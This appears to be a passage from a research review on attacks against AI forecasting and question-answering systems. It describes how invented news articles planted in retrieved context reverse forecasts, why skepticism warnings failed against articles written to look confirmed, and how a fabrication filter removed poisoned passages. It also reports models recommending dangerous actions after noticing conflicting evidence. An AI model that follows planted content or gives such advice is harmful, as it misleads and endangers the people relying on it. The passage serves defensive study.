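Contradictory evidence should make a forecaster less sure, even one that can't tell which article is false. For 41 stock questions, Zhang and Stadie wrote a second invented article that argued for the opposite direction, and put both at the top of the context, followed by three genuine passages. The table shows how often the forecast matched the first article's direction, and how often it was too small to act on. Without any invented article, 68% of forecasts were too small to act on.

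| Invented articles in the context | On the first article's side | Too small to act on |
|---|---|---|
| First article only | 86% | 30% |
| Opposing article only | 9% | 26% |
| Both, with the first article on top | 44% | 31% |
| Both, with the opposing article on top | 35% | 26% |

The models made a confident forecast as often after reading both conflicting articles as after reading only one, and their median forecast was 1.9 times as large as it was without any article. They mentioned the conflict in 83% of their rationales but didn't hedge about the direction in any of the 614.

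In one example, an article said that Texas Instruments had won an $18.5 billion supply contract from Apple, and an opposing article said that the Justice Department had sued Texas Instruments for $2.3 billion over price-fixing. Without the articles, the model expected the company's shares to rise 0.6% over five days. It forecast a 4.0% rise when the contract article came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit article came first.

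These two reports don't contradict each other, since a company can win a contract and face a lawsuit on the same day. A reader who believed both would weigh one against the other and might well settle on a direction, but the order of the reports shouldn't affect that choice. The model also had to give a single expected return, so it couldn't show that the range of possible outcomes had widened. But it could have forecast a small change, as it did on two-thirds of the questions before it was shown the invented articles.

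Combining many agents helped a little here. In the AIA Forecaster, adding the opposing article cut the share of forecasts on the first article's side from 79% to 53%. It left 61% of forecasts too small to act on, still below the 76% without any invented article. The agents that read both articles sided with one or the other, and averaging partly canceled out their forecasts.

### The same problem in question answering

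Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, found a similar gap between noticing a conflict and acting on it, in conversations about health, finance, technical safety and the environment. A simulated user asked a general question, then a specific one, then asked the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence, and finally asked what to do. At each turn the system retrieved five documents and kept the earlier ones in the context. About 30% of the documents in the archive were misleading, and the researchers varied when these could appear. They recorded whether the model acknowledged the conflict in the third turn and whether its advice in the fourth was dangerous.

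Acknowledging the conflict didn't make the advice safer. For each of the four main models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, human raters found that the share of dangerous advice differed by at most about two percentage points between conversations in which the model acknowledged the conflict and those in which it didn't. In a typical failure, the model noted the conflicting evidence and then recommended the dangerous action anyway. In a small human-rated sample from the Qwen2.5 family, this happened in a third of the conversations in which the smallest model acknowledged the conflict, and in 91% of those in which the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did so.

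Yu and colleagues think the failure occurs when the model selects an action, after it has detected the conflict. They found that models gave words such as "conflicting" two to four times as much attention when writing dangerous advice as when writing safe advice, so the models had not overlooked the conflict. A simple classifier could also predict dangerous advice from the model's internal activations at the previous turn, with 64.5% accuracy where chance is 50%.

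The second result is weak support because the classifier did best on the earliest layer it read, where the numbers mostly reflect which words are in the text. With only six scenarios, it may have learned which topics tend to produce dangerous advice. Both results are also correlations, and Yu and colleagues say that researchers would need to change the relevant parts of the network to show where the failure occurs.

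The size of the effect is uncertain too. The automated judge that rated most of the responses agreed poorly with people and rated responses dangerous nearly three times as often as they did. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, almost never gave dangerous advice under the ordinary prompt. The study therefore supports the idea that a model can describe a problem with its evidence without acting on it, but provides little evidence of how often current forecasting models do so.

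Doubt is also less useful in forecasting than in these conversations, where part of the evidence was sound and recommended safer advice. A model that took the conflict seriously could follow that advice. A forecaster that suspects the clearance article can fall back only on its prior estimate and the other passages, and it is nearly as likely to suspect a genuine report as a false one.

### Telling the model to be skeptical

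A warning to doubt what it read nearly stopped GPT-5.5 from following false sentences in the trivia test, but in that test the model usually knew the correct answer already.

Yu and colleagues tried several such instructions, and the results depended on the model. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty lowered its rate of dangerous advice from 15% to 8%, as judged by people. The same instruction slightly raised Llama 3 8B's rate, as judged by the automated judge, and telling that model to be skeptical raised its rate from 39% to 52%. Almost every instruction made the models acknowledge conflicts more often, whether or not their advice improved.

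Lu and Zhang gave one of their forecasters a more detailed warning that most such questions resolve No and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. They also told it to treat speculative or single-source reports skeptically. Five invented articles shifted its average forecast by 0.22 after the effect of the balanced articles was subtracted, compared with 0.18 for the basic forecaster.

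The warning may still have helped, because the same forecaster also selected articles more strictly, and that may have hurt the forecasts by more than the warning improved them. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test each change without the other.

The warning's wording suggests that it was unlikely to work against these articles. It allowed the model to move far from the base rate when reports described "concrete, confirmed developments", and the articles were written to look like such reports. In the Tether article, a company spokesperson confirms the bankruptcy. The model also saw up to five agreeing articles about each event, so none looked like a single-source report. Lu and Zhang describe attacked runs of the forecaster without the warning, in which it called the invented events "recent confirmed developments" in its reasoning and explicitly set the base rate aside.

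Zhang and Stadie measured all their reversal rates with a mild warning in the prompt that the evidence "may be incomplete or unreliable; weigh it critically". They didn't run the same forecasts without the warning, so its effect is unknown, but it clearly didn't prevent the reversals.

### Removing suspect articles before the forecast

A system can also remove the passages a model doubts before the model forecasts. Zhang and Stadie had each model judge every retrieved passage with the question about fabrication, then forecast from those it had not rejected. This removed 99.7% of the invented articles and cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, about the rate expected by chance.

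How a system asks a model to assess an article matters a good deal. One of the five simple systems already graded each passage as correct, ambiguous or incorrect and dropped the incorrect ones, but the invented article still reversed 84% of opposing forecasts, as large a share as in the others.

The filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and 47% of genuine articles that the researchers had added as fresh news. On days without an attack, the filter changed 27% of decisions, while rerunning the same system changed 18%. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on stayed that large and in the same direction. Zhang and Stadie found no clear loss of accuracy, but their share price forecasts were right only about half the time to begin with, so the test could hardly have detected one. On questions where the news helps, removing a third of it would probably reduce accuracy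 more.

The genuine articles with one altered fact reversed 32% of opposing forecasts both with and without the filter.
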